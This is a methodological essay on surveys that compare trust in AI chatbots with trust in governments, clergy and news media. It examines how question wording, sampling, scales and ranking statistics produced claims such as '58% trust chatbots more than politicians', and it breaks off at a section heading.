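# Methodological pitfalls in surveys that compare trust in AI with trust in institutions

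## What do these surveys ask, and what have they reported?

Pollsters have long asked people how much they trust the government, the courts, the press or the clergy, and some now ask about artificial intelligence too. In several results published in 2025 and 2026, chatbots (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in conversation) ranked above politicians, civil servants or government sources. Over the same period, and sometimes in the same country, other pollsters found AI among the things people trust least. The surveys differ in their questions, their respondents, and how the pollsters turn answers into a ranking.

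### The terms

A trust battery is a set of survey items that repeats one trust question for a list of people, institutions or technologies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs one on public bodies. Across its member countries, 40% of people report high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% report low or no trust. The civil service, local government, police and courts all score higher than the national government. Gallup similarly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of different occupations. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* reports that in Gallup's 2025 ratings, 75% rated nurses high or very high and 27% rated the clergy that way, down from 56% for the clergy in the early 2000s.

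Pollsters calculate percentages like these separately for each item, as the share of people who trust it, and then rank the items. Respondents do not have to compare nurses with priests.

The referent is what a respondent has in mind when answering. Someone who hears "the government" may think of the president, the tax office or the party in power. Someone who hears "AI chatbots" may think of the assistant that helped them write a letter, or of the clumsy program on a bank's website. Two people with the same opinion of ChatGPT can therefore give different answers.

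The surveys also differ in how they recruit respondents. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for an online panel, such as the one run by Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. Nobody knows what chance any given member of the public had of being included. For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, with known chances, from a list covering nearly the whole population. The research institute NORC builds its AmeriSpeak panel this way, by drawing American households from address lists.

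### The Global Dialogues

The ranking that journalists and campaigners cite most often comes from *Global Dialogues*, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP is a research organisation that wants the public to have more say over AI, because a small share of the people AI will affect make the decisions about it. It recruits participants through Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online platform for large group discussions. CIP repeats a core set of questions each round to track change, and invites AI companies, governments and civil society groups to add their own. It had run similar exercises earlier, in 2023 and 2024, with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI institute as "committed audiences", which promised to take the public's views into account.

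The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) describes its trust questions most fully in *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The post draws on four survey rounds: the third, with 986 people in March 2025; the fourth, with 1,058 in May; the fifth, with 1,065, which CIP also dates to May; and the sixth, with 1,032 in August. CIP asked participants to what extent they trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and asked the same about faith or community leaders. For AI companies, it asked to what extent participants trust them "to do what is right", and this difference in wording could by itself change the answers. CIP separately asked whether participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

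Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of respondents in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In that round, 35% trusted AI companies, compared with about 34% in CIP's summary of the whole year. Chatbots ranked below only family doctors and public research institutions, and above faith leaders, corporations and civil servants.

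CIP published distrust as well as trust only for the comparison with faith and community leaders. The share of people who trusted chatbots was about 12 percentage points higher than the share who trusted these leaders (CIP writes "12.45%", evidently meaning points), and the share who outright distrusted the leaders was 13.3 points higher than the share who outright distrusted chatbots. Net trust, the share who trust an item minus the share who distrust it, was therefore nearly 26 points lower for the leaders. The gap in net trust is about twice the gap in trust alone, though both come from the same answers.

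The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports three different figures for how many people trust chatbots. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which summarizes seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, gives 58% in a passage about elected representatives and 55% in the next paragraph, about AI companies. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50%. The figures differ partly because they come from different rounds. The 58% is from the fourth round, while a footnote says the 50% combines the third, fourth and sixth rounds, with 3,076 people in total. CIP does not say which round the 55% comes from.

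If 58% of the 1,058 people in the fourth round trusted their chatbot (about 614 people), and 50% of the pooled 3,076 did (1,538 people), then about 924 of the 2,018 people in the third and sixth rounds did, or 46%. The fourth round would then be about 12 points above the average of the other two. In a random sample of a thousand people, chance moves a share by about three points either way, so a 12-point gap needs some other cause, whether a change in the question, in which answers CIP counted as trust, or in the mix of participants.

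The last of these looks the least likely, because the item on AI and government decisions hardly moved. Agreement was 38% in the pooled rounds, 38% in the fourth round and 37% in the Index, and a group unusually keen on AI would presumably have raised both measures. Another possible explanation is the subject of the fourth round, which was relationships between people and AI. Participants who had spent part of an hour on questions about emotional support, companionship and romance may have pictured a friendlier chatbot than they otherwise would. This is a guess, but anyone could test it with the open dataset linked in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*.

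If the share of respondents who trust the chatbot were lower, at 46%, and trust in elected representatives stayed near 28%, the chatbot would still rank well ahead. But its lead would shrink from 30 points to 18, and a majority would no longer trust it.

Only 37% or 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf, and the rest disagreed or had no settled view. In its snapshot post, CIP writes that "the global public consistently reported" this belief, and uses it as evidence under the heading that people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. The item supports that claim less strongly than CIP suggests.

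When a reader asked about its method, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) said it had surveyed about 1,000 people from around 70 countries in a "stratified representative sample", meaning one with set numbers of people from different groups. These participants still came from a panel of volunteers.

### What CIP concludes about democracy

CIP treats the ranking as a warning. It says that the same people who report low trust in governments and high trust in chatbots also distrust the companies that make the chatbots, so they confide in and take guidance from systems whose owners they neither elected nor trust. CIP thinks regulators are looking in the wrong place, because they check single answers for falsehood or harm while influence builds up over many conversations. On this view, a chatbot that consistently agrees with a user can strengthen a false belief without ever stating a falsehood.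 As evidence, CIP cites its own finding that 44.5% of participants felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, while 4.8% felt less certain.

CIP's boldest suggestion is that the shift from democratic institutions to algorithms may be "one of the most significant institutional trust transfers in recent history", though it cautions that it is "too early to tell". Evidence of a transfer would have to show that trust in institutions fell and trust in chatbots rose, preferably among the same people. The published rounds mostly show levels of trust over five months of 2025. The OECD found that trust in national governments slipped a little between 2021 and 2023 and then stabilised on average, during years in which hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots. This counts against the idea that chatbots have been drawing trust away from governments, but it isn't conclusive, because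 the OECD's members are a narrower group than CIP's 70 countries.

Low trust in politicians predates chatbots, and CIP's finding about trust in chatbots and their makers doesn't depend on people having shifted their trust from institutions to AI. If more than half of users trust a chatbot but a third trust its maker, regulators have a reason to care about that gap, even if nobody has stopped trusting parliament.

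### How the headline spread

Lena Slachmuijlder's Tech and Social Cohesion article reported both shares and summarized the difference as "thirty percent more people" trusting the chatbot. The gap is 30 percentage points; in relative terms, more than twice as many people trusted the chatbot. On 30 September 2025, Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) repeated the 58% and 28% figures. It acknowledged that comparing chatbots with elected officials is "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison", since a chatbot can serve as companion, cheerleader and therapist and an official seldom does. But its next paragraph described trust as "flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions".

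CIP's own Index drops the 28% figure and says that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". This presents the share who trust chatbots as the share who trust them more than politicians, whether or not the answers support that comparison. The Index's wording spread the most widely, and readers who see it don't have the 28% to compare it with.

It reached a wider public in August 2026 through CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. The headline goes beyond the article, which gives no figure for trust in social media. The finding about social media it repeats, from CIP's summary, is that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does. The writer also took a result about help with decisions on local services, such as taxes and permits, to mean that people would let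 an AI agent set tax policy.

The article also reports newer CIP figures. When CIP asked who would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% of respondents chose an AI system, about 31% chose a person, and nearly three in ten chose neither. This question has respondents compare the two directly, and AI leads by about 9 points, far less than the 30-point lead. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the newer question compares AI with "a person" rather than a politician. Only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the actual choice, whereas 37% agreed in 2025 that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. This suggests that many people who think AI could make better decisions would still not let it make them.

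### Chatbots beside pastors, broadcasters and brands

The other ranking that people often quote alongside CIP's comes from a US poll by Barna Group, a company that studies religion in the United States, working with Gloo, a listed technology company that serves churches. They first announced it in a Gloo press release of 19 February, *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026). Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) gives a fuller account. Barna polled 1,514 US adults online in November 2025, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and income, and 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. The share was 39% in Generation Z and 44% among millennials, though Christianity Daily gives 40% for millennials.

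The statement itself contains the comparison, so agreeing with it means rating AI as trustworthy as a pastor, not more so. Agreement doesn't show how much the respondent trusts either one, and a person who would take spiritual advice from neither could sincerely agree. Christianity Daily reports that 27% of non-Christians agreed, against 34% of practising Christians. Some of those non-Christians may think well of AI advice, and some may simply think little of pastors.

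Among practising Christians, 60% disagreed with the statement, 83% were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture and 72% were concerned about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. Yet 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI with their own spiritual growth, a combination that Daniel Copeland, who runs research at Barna, called "genuinely confounding". Barna deserves credit for reporting both the concern and the trust, which most of those who repeated the poll did not do. In June 2026 the Washington Informer ran Boulware's *Survey* (2026), whose headline continued "One in Three Americans Trust AI as Much as a Pastor", omitting the restriction to spiritual advice. Ghauri's *Every now and then I catch myself saying ‘thank you’*, a later essay by a builder of AI agents, described the poll as being about Americans who trust "their chatbot as much as their priest", and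 presented CIP's result in the next paragraph as if the two measured the same thing.

Other surveys compare trust in sources of information. The communications firm Proof Strategies polled 1,501 US adults in November 2025 and found that 37% trust AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% for the US government, 51% for local television and 47% for local newspapers. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* concluded that they do, but only for information.

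AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which used a probability sample, found less trust. It interviewed US adults from the AmeriSpeak panel between 29 July and 10 August 2026. Only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. The remaining 42% or so took a middle position or gave no answer. Counting all of them as trusting AI would put trust at about half the public, while counting only the confident would put it at 9%.

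The polling company Morning Consult tracks trust in brands and industries instead of public institutions. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranked AI tenth out of 198 categories for distrust, on a measure that accounts for how many people know each brand. Of the AI brands among the more than 3,000 that the company tracks, 60% fell into the most distrusted quarter. Trust was also falling while use rose. The survey covers commercial brands and not elected representatives. A product can rank near the bottom of a list of household names and still rank above politicians on another list, so a chatbot's rank depends heavily on what the pollster compares it with.

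### What people use the ranking for

People cite these results for different purposes, and some of their arguments don't depend on chatbots being more trusted than politicians. Hasan Aljabbouli, a computer scientist at New York University quoted by CleanTechnica, argues that AI providers must keep their information accurate and balanced because it could sway voters. That argument requires only that many people trust chatbots, so it holds whether the share is 46% or 58%, and it would hold even if people trusted politicians more. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on mind and ethics at the same university, worries that private, personalised conversations would make political bias hard for researchers to detect. That concern also depends on how many people use chatbots and believe them.

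Slachmuijlder and Project Liberty use the gap to argue that if chatbots win trust by being present and responsive, governments should learn to respond too. Both point to online tools for public deliberation, such as the platform on which residents of Reykjavik propose and vote on ideas for their city. The best evidence for giving citizens a voice is an OECD survey that Slachmuijlder cites, in which 69% of people who feel they have a voice in what government does report high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none. This evidence does not depend on comparing trust in government with trust in chatbots.

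Project Liberty cites CIP's figures alongside the Albanian government's appointment of a chatbot, Diella, as a minister, which it presents as a sign that the trust gap is "no longer just theoretical". The gap could lend such an appointment legitimacy only if people trusted an AI more than an official to do the official's job and wanted the AI to make the decisions. CIP asked about trust to act in a person's best interests, without naming a job. When it later asked about handing over the decision, fewer than 4% of people were willing.

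## Does "58% trust chatbots more than politicians" follow from the answers?

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) claimed that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. It based this on two separate questions, in which 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials. Showing whom people trust more requires a paired comparison, which compares each person's two answers and counts those who trust the chatbot more. The two shares set limits on that count but don't determine it.

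### The limits that two shares set

In the simplest case, each participant either trusts or doesn't trust each of the two, so everyone belongs to one of four groups. If x percent trust both, then 58 − x percent trust only the chatbot, 28 − x percent trust only the representative, and the remaining 14 + x percent trust neither. No group can have fewer than zero members, so x is between 0 and 28.

| | Largest possible overlap | No link between the answers | No overlap |
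|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Trust only the chatbot | 30% | 42% | 58% |
| Trust only the representative | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust neither | 42% | 30% | 14% |

Therefore, between 30% and 58% of the sample trust the chatbot but not their representative. CIP's sentence uses the top of that range. That figure is right only if none of the roughly 300 people who trust their representative also trusts a chatbot, which is hard to believe.

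The true overlap is probably toward the high end, because people who trust one thing often trust others. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) has some evidence that people who trust their government tend to expect more of its use of AI. Government AI isn't a personal chatbot, but if trust in politicians and trust in chatbots are linked in a similar way, the overlap is larger than in the middle column and fewer than 42% trust only the chatbot.

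In every column, the people who trust only the chatbot outnumber those who trust only the representative by 30 points, because this gap doesn't depend on the overlap. CIP could have reported the gap instead, since the two shares fully support it.

### Degrees of trust

CIP asked *to what extent* people trust each item, so sorting the answers into trust and no trust loses some of the differences in degree. Suppose the scale has five steps, from "strongly distrust" through a neutral middle to "strongly trust", and a pollster counts the top two as trust. A participant who strongly trusts chatbots and somewhat trusts politicians counts as trusting both, but trusts chatbots more. A participant who is neutral about chatbots and strongly distrusts politicians counts as trusting neither, but also trusts chatbots more.

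With a five-step scale, the lower limit stays at 30%, because anyone who trusts the chatbot but not the politician has rated the chatbot higher. The upper limit rises to 100%. In the first column of the table, this happens if the 28% who trust both trust the chatbot strongly and the politician somewhat, and the 42% who trust neither are neutral about the chatbot and distrust the politician. Everyone then rates the chatbot higher, and the published shares are still 58% and 28%.

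The same column is also compatible with the opposite result. If the 28% trust the politician strongly and the chatbot only somewhat, and the 42% are neutral about the politician and distrust the chatbot, then 70% of participants rate the politician higher, with no change in the published shares.

No real public looks like either of these extreme cases, but they show that the two top-two percentages don't tell us much about how many participants trust chatbots more than politicians. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, so the 58% in CIP's sentence could be right by luck. Publishing how many people chose each step for each item would narrow the range. A cross-tabulation, which counts how many participants gave each combination of two answers, would give the exact figure. CIP's summaries of the result don't include one, but its dataset is open, and anyone who has each participant's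 answers could do the calculation in a few minutes.

### Asking for the comparison directly

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) made only one direct comparison in 2025, asking participants whether AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Across the rounds CIP pooled, 38% agreed. In the plain split, if 38% trusted only the chatbot, 20% of participants would trust both, which is a believable overlap of about seven in ten of those who trust their representative.

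The match may be a coincidence, though. The item is about AI in general and the quality of decisions, while the trust item is about the good faith of the participant's own chatbot. Somebody can think a chatbot means well and still expect it to make poor decisions as a member of parliament. The item's agree/disagree format also tends to raise agreement. Even so, 38% agreement on a question that names both sides is poor support for a claim of 58%.

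Another study, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), made the comparison within each person. Participants in Singapore ranked three possible providers of a fact-checking service: the Singapore government, Singapore news outlets and AI systems. The government came first and AI last. The researchers used the Friedman test, which takes each person's ranking and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. They then compared each pair of providers with a test based on the difference between each person's two answers, and every pair differed.

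They also reported agreement among participants as 0.48, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). Combined with the test result, this value implies about 490 participants. The government's first place was clear, but a good many participants gave a different order, which an average position can't show.

The participants also rated how strongly they trusted information from each provider on a seven-point scale. The means were 5.45 for the government, 5.01 for news outlets and 4.51 for AI. This is roughly the reverse of CIP's order, though for only one task in one country. A claim that people trust one source more than another needs this kind of evidence.

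### Where the word "more" stands

The error in CIP's Index is easy to make because moving one word changes the claim. "More people trust chatbots than elected leaders" compares two head counts, and 58% against 28% supports it. "People trust chatbots more than elected leaders" compares each person's trust in the two. The headline at Tech and Social Cohesion correctly uses the first form, while the heading in the Collective Intelligence Project's snapshot post uses the second. The Index's sentence is the second form with "58% of" added at the start.

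The article under that correct headline makes a different mistake. It reports "thirty percent more people" where the difference is thirty percentage points. Thirty percent more than 28% is a little over 36%, so the error makes the finding sound weaker than it is.

### How the choice of statistic changes the order

A pollster who avoids both errors and only wants to rank a list has at least three common ways to do it: the share who trust each item (called the "top-two-box" share when it combines the top two points of a scale), net trust, and the mean score. Each has two versions, depending on whether the pollster includes people who answered "don't know".

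A reader can try most of these on figures from the *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), published by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. For the report, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2025. The report gives trust and net trust for named AI systems, averaged over the six countries. Subtracting net trust from trust gives distrust, and the remaining columns can be calculated from there, give or take a point of rounding.

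| System | Trust | Distrust | Neither, or no view | Net trust | Trust among those who take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | 54% | +12 | 63% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 11% | 71% | +7 | 62% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 7% | 81% | +5 | 63% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 16% | 72% | −4 | 43% |

ChatGPT has by far the largest share of people who trust it, and Copilot and Meta AI tie for the smallest. On net trust, Copilot is nine points ahead of Meta AI and close behind Gemini. Among people who say they either trust or distrust a chatbot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are level, and Meta AI is about 20 points behind. ChatGPT's lead in the first column is therefore almost entirely because more people have heard of it. Between 68% and 79% of people in each of the six countries had heard of ChatGPT, while fewer than 30% had heard of Copilot in France, Japan and Argentina.

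A mean score has the same problem, and it also depends on how the "neither, or no view" column is treated. If trust is scored as +1, distrust as −1 and everything else as 0, the means are net trust divided by a hundred, or +0.12 for ChatGPT and +0.05 for Copilot. If everyone in that column is counted as a "don't know" and dropped, both means are +0.26. The true means lie somewhere in between, depending on how many of those people are neutral and how many have never thought about it.

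Strong distrust also lowers a mean on a longer scale more than mild answers do, so an item that fewer people trust can have the higher mean. If 58% of people "somewhat trust" item A and the other 42% "strongly distrust" it, while 28% "somewhat trust" item B and 72% are neutral, then on a scale from 1 to 5, A has a mean of 2.74 and B has a mean of 3.28. B has the higher mean although only about half as many people trust it. A disliked politician with a loyal following is in A's position, and an unfamiliar chatbot may well be in B's.

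The effect matters most when a list mixes AI with older institutions. The Reuters Institute also found that fewer people trust ChatGPT than trust the news in every country except Argentina. Most people presumably have a view of the news, but more than half neither trust nor distrust ChatGPT, and reporting only the share who trust it counts them all against it. Excluding such people from both figures would raise ChatGPT's a good deal and the news's much less. Whether that would reverse the order depends on how many people distrust the news. For this reason, the Institute tells readers to interpret the data on individual systems with caution, and publishes net trust as an alternative.

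### Everyone, or only the users?

Pollsters often exclude people without a view by putting the question only to users. In 2025, 54% of the Reuters Institute's respondents had seen an AI-generated answer to a web search in the past week, and 50% of those trusted such answers. That is about 27% of all respondents, close to the 29% who trust ChatGPT. A headline writer could report "half" or "about a quarter" from the same answers.

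The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which adds Australia, Finland and Norway to the six countries, has even higher figures for users. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report, puts trust in AI's answers at 75% among people who asked factual questions, 76% among those who wanted advice and 72% among those who looked for news. Simon adds that many people hold no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy. About 20% of people across the six original countries use AI for advice in a given week, so around 15% of people there both ask AI for advice and trust it.

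The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* takes its figures from another 2026 Reuters Institute publication, the Digital News Report, in which 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. Simon's figure for people who used AI for news is 72%. The difference may come from how the surveys define a user, which countries they cover, or what respondents were asked to trust, since trusting AI-generated news in general is a larger step than trusting a particular answer one received.

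Which of these bases is right depends on the purpose. Non-users belong in the count when estimating how many voters a biased chatbot could mislead, because the chatbot can't reach them directly, but not when measuring how well the product satisfies people who know it. The percentages in a list aren't directly comparable if only users rate the chatbot and everyone rates the government.

### The people in the middle

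Pollsters also decide whether to offer a neutral answer. Morning Consult, whose brand ranking put AI among the most distrusted categories, asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", with "don't know / no opinion" as the fifth choice, according to Laughlin. Because that scale has no midpoint, lukewarm respondents have to lean one way or choose "don't know / no opinion", and those who pick "some" may be counted as trusting. The OECD uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which 5 is neutral, and also offers "don't know".

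The OECD's 2025 survey asked people how confident they are that government agencies will achieve six things when they use AI. It counted answers from 6 to 10 as confident and from 0 to 4 as not confident. On each item, between 9% and 11% answered "don't know", and with neutral answers added, the undecided share reached about a quarter. On the OECD's general question about trust in national government, 40% report high or moderately high trust and 43% low or none, which leaves 17% in neither group. Dropping the undecided will therefore change the AI result more than the government result.

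The group that took neither side is large enough to change how the result can be reported. Asked whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, 37% of respondents were confident and 36% were not. It would be accurate to report either that just over a third of people believe it or that those with an opinion split almost evenly.

The OECD's headline that most people remain sceptical depends on a similar choice. The OECD sorts respondents by how many of the six things they are confident about, counting only answers of 6 or higher as confident, and labels the 35% who are confident about none of them "very skeptical". A person who answered 5 or "don't know" all six times would get that label too unless the OECD excluded such people, and its description of the method includes no such step. The OECD acknowledges the many neutral and "don't know" answers and reads them as a lack of information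 or experience. That reading is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the same people very sceptical.

### How certain is a place in the list?

All of this would matter even if a pollster had questioned the entire population. Sampling adds random error, about 3 points either way for a thousand people at the usual 95% level. Edelman (2023), a public relations firm that runs a yearly survey of trust in institutions, gives a margin of 2.9 points for a country sample of about 1,150, and 4.1 points for questions it asks only half the sample. The Reuters Institute says its surveys have no conventional margin of error because YouGov's respondents are volunteers, and it advises against reading anything into differences of 2 points or less.

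A ranking depends on differences between shares. When the same people rate two items, their answers are not independent, so a test of the difference has to use the covariance, which measures how far trusting one item goes with trusting the other. Let b be the proportion who trust only the first item and c the proportion who trust only the second. The variance of the difference is (b + c − (b − c)²) / n, where n is the number of people, and the margin of error is 1.96 times its square root. People who trust both items or neither affect the variance only through n.

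Suppose 50% of 1,000 people trust the police and 47% trust the courts. If 10% trust only the police and 7% trust only the courts, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 2.5 points, so the police lead is larger than chance would explain. If 30% trust only the police and 27% trust only the courts, the margin is 4.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The published shares are the same in both cases, so a reader who compares their separate 3-point margins will draw the same conclusion each time and be wrong in at least one case.

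Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why chatbots came out ahead in CIP's survey. With 1,058 participants, the 30-point gap between trust in chatbots and trust in politicians has a margin of error between 2.8 and 5.3 points, depending on how many participants trust both. Chatbots also lead faith and community leaders by 12 points, and the margin on that gap can't exceed about 6 points. These margins assume a random sample, but CIP's participants were volunteers.

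Ranks in the middle of a long list are harder to establish. Ten items make 45 pairs, and if the public trusted all ten equally, a pollster who tested each pair at the 5% level would still find about two statistically significant differences on average. Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a method that deals with this and applied it to rankings of countries by pupils' test scores and of American neighbourhoods by social mobility. The method compares every pair, using margins of error wide enough to allow for the number of comparisons. For each item, the analyst counts how many others are clearly above it and how many are clearly below. The ranks that remain possible form the item's confidence set. In a list of ten, an item with two others clearly above it and five clearly below could be third, fourth or fifth. Items close together in the list nearly always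 have overlapping confidence sets, so their printed order carries little information.

The four AI systems are a small example, with the Reuters Institute's 2-point rule used in place of the proper test. By the share who trust them, ChatGPT is first, Gemini is second, and Copilot and Meta AI could each be third or fourth. By net trust, Meta AI is clearly fourth, and Gemini and Copilot could each be second or third. Net trust is also noisier, because chance affects the distrusting share as well. In a random sample of 2,000, ChatGPT's margin of error would be about 2 points on the trusting share and 3 on net trust.

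An item's rank can also change when the list grows. The polling company Ipsos (2026) added AI chatbots, tech entrepreneurs and personal trainers to its yearly index of trustworthiness, and three new entries can push an old one down three places even if nobody's opinion of it changes. CIP claims that only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots, but that third place applies only to the list CIP used. How secure that rank is depends on the gap between chatbots and the next item down, and on whether CIP uses the 58% from its fourth round or the 50% from its pooled rounds.

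## How much does the wording of the trust question change the answer?

Two recent polls of British adults had opposite results on whether people trust chatbots more than the news. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, a report for the Oxford Internet Institute, found that more people trust chatbots than trust newspapers and television on each of six topics. The polling company YouGov found that 14% of Britons trust chatbots as sources of factual information, compared with 46% for television news and 13% for tabloid newspapers.

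### Two British polls

The OII surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They rated how far they trust the accuracy of information from each of six sources on two topics picked at random for each person, so about 670 people answered on each topic, whereas YouGov asked about factual information in general. Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work* (2025) reported YouGov's figures in July 2025, about five months before the OII's fieldwork.

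| | OII | YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Four labelled steps: not at all, not very much, somewhat, very much | 0 to 10 |
| Answers counted as trust | "Somewhat" and "very much" | 6 or higher |
| Chatbots | 63% to 71% on five topics, 38% on personal relationships | 14% |
| News | Newspapers and television together: 42% to 60% on the same five topics, 30% on relationships | Television news 46%, tabloids 13% |

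About the same share of people trust the news in both polls, but the share trusting chatbots differs by about 50 points. A scale that made people more generous to every source can't explain that difference.

The scales could still matter if they affect measured trust in chatbots more than in television. The OII's scale has no midpoint, so some lukewarm people count as trusting, whereas on YouGov's scale they can pick 5, which doesn't count as trusting. Many people are lukewarm about AI. The Reuters Institute found that a significant minority were neutral even among people who had seen AI answers in their web searches.

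But the scale can't account for the whole difference. On the five topics, between 16% and 24% of the OII's participants trusted chatbots "very much", and it is hard to imagine them giving a chatbot 5 out of 10 or less. If YouGov had polled people with the same opinions, it should have found more than 14% even if nobody who answered "somewhat" had given a chatbot more than 5.

The respondents probably differed too. The OII recruited through Prolific, and 93% of its participants had used a chatbot, whereas 38% of YouGov's respondents said they never use AI for leisure, work or study. YouGov's breakdown by use would help, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives 14% for the whole public, 14% for people who ever use AI and 3% for people who never have. If 38% of the public never use AI, the figure for users should be nearer 21%.

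YouGov's figure for people who use AI for fact-finding every day is more informative. Of these users, 43% gave chatbots 6 or higher, the same share that gave those scores to broadsheet newspapers and news podcasts. That is 20 points below the OII's lowest figure on the five topics. In September 2025 Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked users of particular AI tools to what extent they trust what the tool tells them, and between 70% and 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users answered "a fair amount" or "a lot". YouGov's daily fact-finders should be at least as keen on AI as the average ChatGPT user, so the most likely reason for the gap between 43% and 70% is that people say "a fair amount" more readily than they give 6 out of 10.

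The scale and the respondents therefore both seem to matter, but their separate contributions are unknown because no one gave both questions to the same people. Other differences between the surveys also confound the comparison. Only the OII named a topic. It also treated newspapers and television as one source, so a participant who trusts the BBC but despises the tabloids had to give them a single score, which probably lowered the score for broadcasters.

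### Trust whom to do what?

*Measuring trust in social surveys*, a briefing from the EU-funded research project PERITIA, uses a formula from philosophy, "A trusts B to do X." Most sets of survey questions about trust leave out X. The OII's survey varied X, and the table gives the percentage of respondents who trust each source at least somewhat.

| Topic | Experts | Online search | Friends and family | Chatbots | Newspapers and television | Social media |
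|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 88 | 90 | 87 | 71 | 57 | 32 |
| Climate change | 91 | 81 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 28 |
| Legal matters | 97 | 85 | 76 | 69 | 42 | 18 |
| Health issues | 97 | 82 | 80 | 67 | 42 | 19 |
| Elections | 87 | 79 | 80 | 63 | 56 | 27 |
| Personal relationships | 78 | 48 | 90 | 38 | 30 | 18 |

Trust in chatbots varies by as much as 33 points across topics, which is more than their lead over the news on any topic, but their rank hardly changes. They rank fourth on five topics and third on climate change, where fewer people trust their friends and family.

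Chatbots lead newspapers and television by 27 points on legal matters and 25 on health, but by only 7 on elections, which newspapers and broadcasters cover intensively. With 670 people per topic, the margin of error on the elections lead could be almost 7 points. "People trust chatbots more than the news" is true of this sample, but much of the lead comes from topics on which few people would turn to a newspaper for advice.

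The list includes no politicians or public officials, so these results don't show whether people trust chatbots more than their representatives. The OII used "experts" to mean a specialist in each subject.

People can somewhat trust a chatbot's information and still check it. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents described AI answers as a first pass that they verify elsewhere, especially on health or politics. Trust falls sharply when the question is about AI taking actions rather than providing information. In the same month as the OII's survey, YouGov found that 18% of UK adults trust AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval.

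### Three questions in one American survey

Asking the same people several questions avoids differences between samples. AP-NORC asked 1,036 American adults about AI in three different ways in the summer of 2026. It had asked similar questions in 2024.

| Question | Rated item | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is it based on factual information? (always or often) | Results from AI chat programs | 8% | 16% |
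| How often is it based on factual information? (always or often) | Decisions made by policymakers | 10% | 10% |
| How much do you trust its information about the government? (a great deal or quite a bit) | AI chatbots | 3% | 7% |
| How much do you trust its information about the government? (a great deal or quite a bit) | Federal agencies | 18% | 11% |
| How much do you trust its information about the government? (a great deal or quite a bit) | The president | 19% | 15% |
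| How confident are you that it is reliable and factual? (extremely or very) | Information from AI chatbots or search results | 5% | 9% |

On the first question, chatbots overtook policymakers between the two surveys and now lead by 6 points. On the second, they came last of 15 sources, behind social media, businesses and the president. An AP-NORC slide heading called AI the least trusted source of information about the government, but a writer could have headlined the same survey "More Americans see facts behind chatbots than behind policymakers".

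The question about facts favours chatbots, and the question about government information favours federal agencies. A policymaker's decision about abortion or taxes depends partly on values, and half of these respondents said they rely on their own values more than on facts when thinking about abortion. People can therefore doubt that decisions rest on facts without thinking policymakers dishonest. The question suits chatbots better because their output is mostly information. Federal agencies, however, hold the information about the government that chatbots only pass on.

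The neighbouring items also affect how a figure looks. In *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*, Swenson and Sanders (2024) presented the 8% for chatbots as a sign of distrust. They left out the 10% for policymakers' decisions and the 11% for debates between candidates, and 8% is unremarkable next to those figures.

The rise from 8% to 16% is also harder to interpret because AP-NORC added "such as ChatGPT or Claude" to the item in 2026. People also had more faith in AI on the other two questions, including one whose chatbot item kept its wording, so part of the rise is surely real. How much a brand name changes what people picture is a separate question.

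### Trust, confidence and distrust

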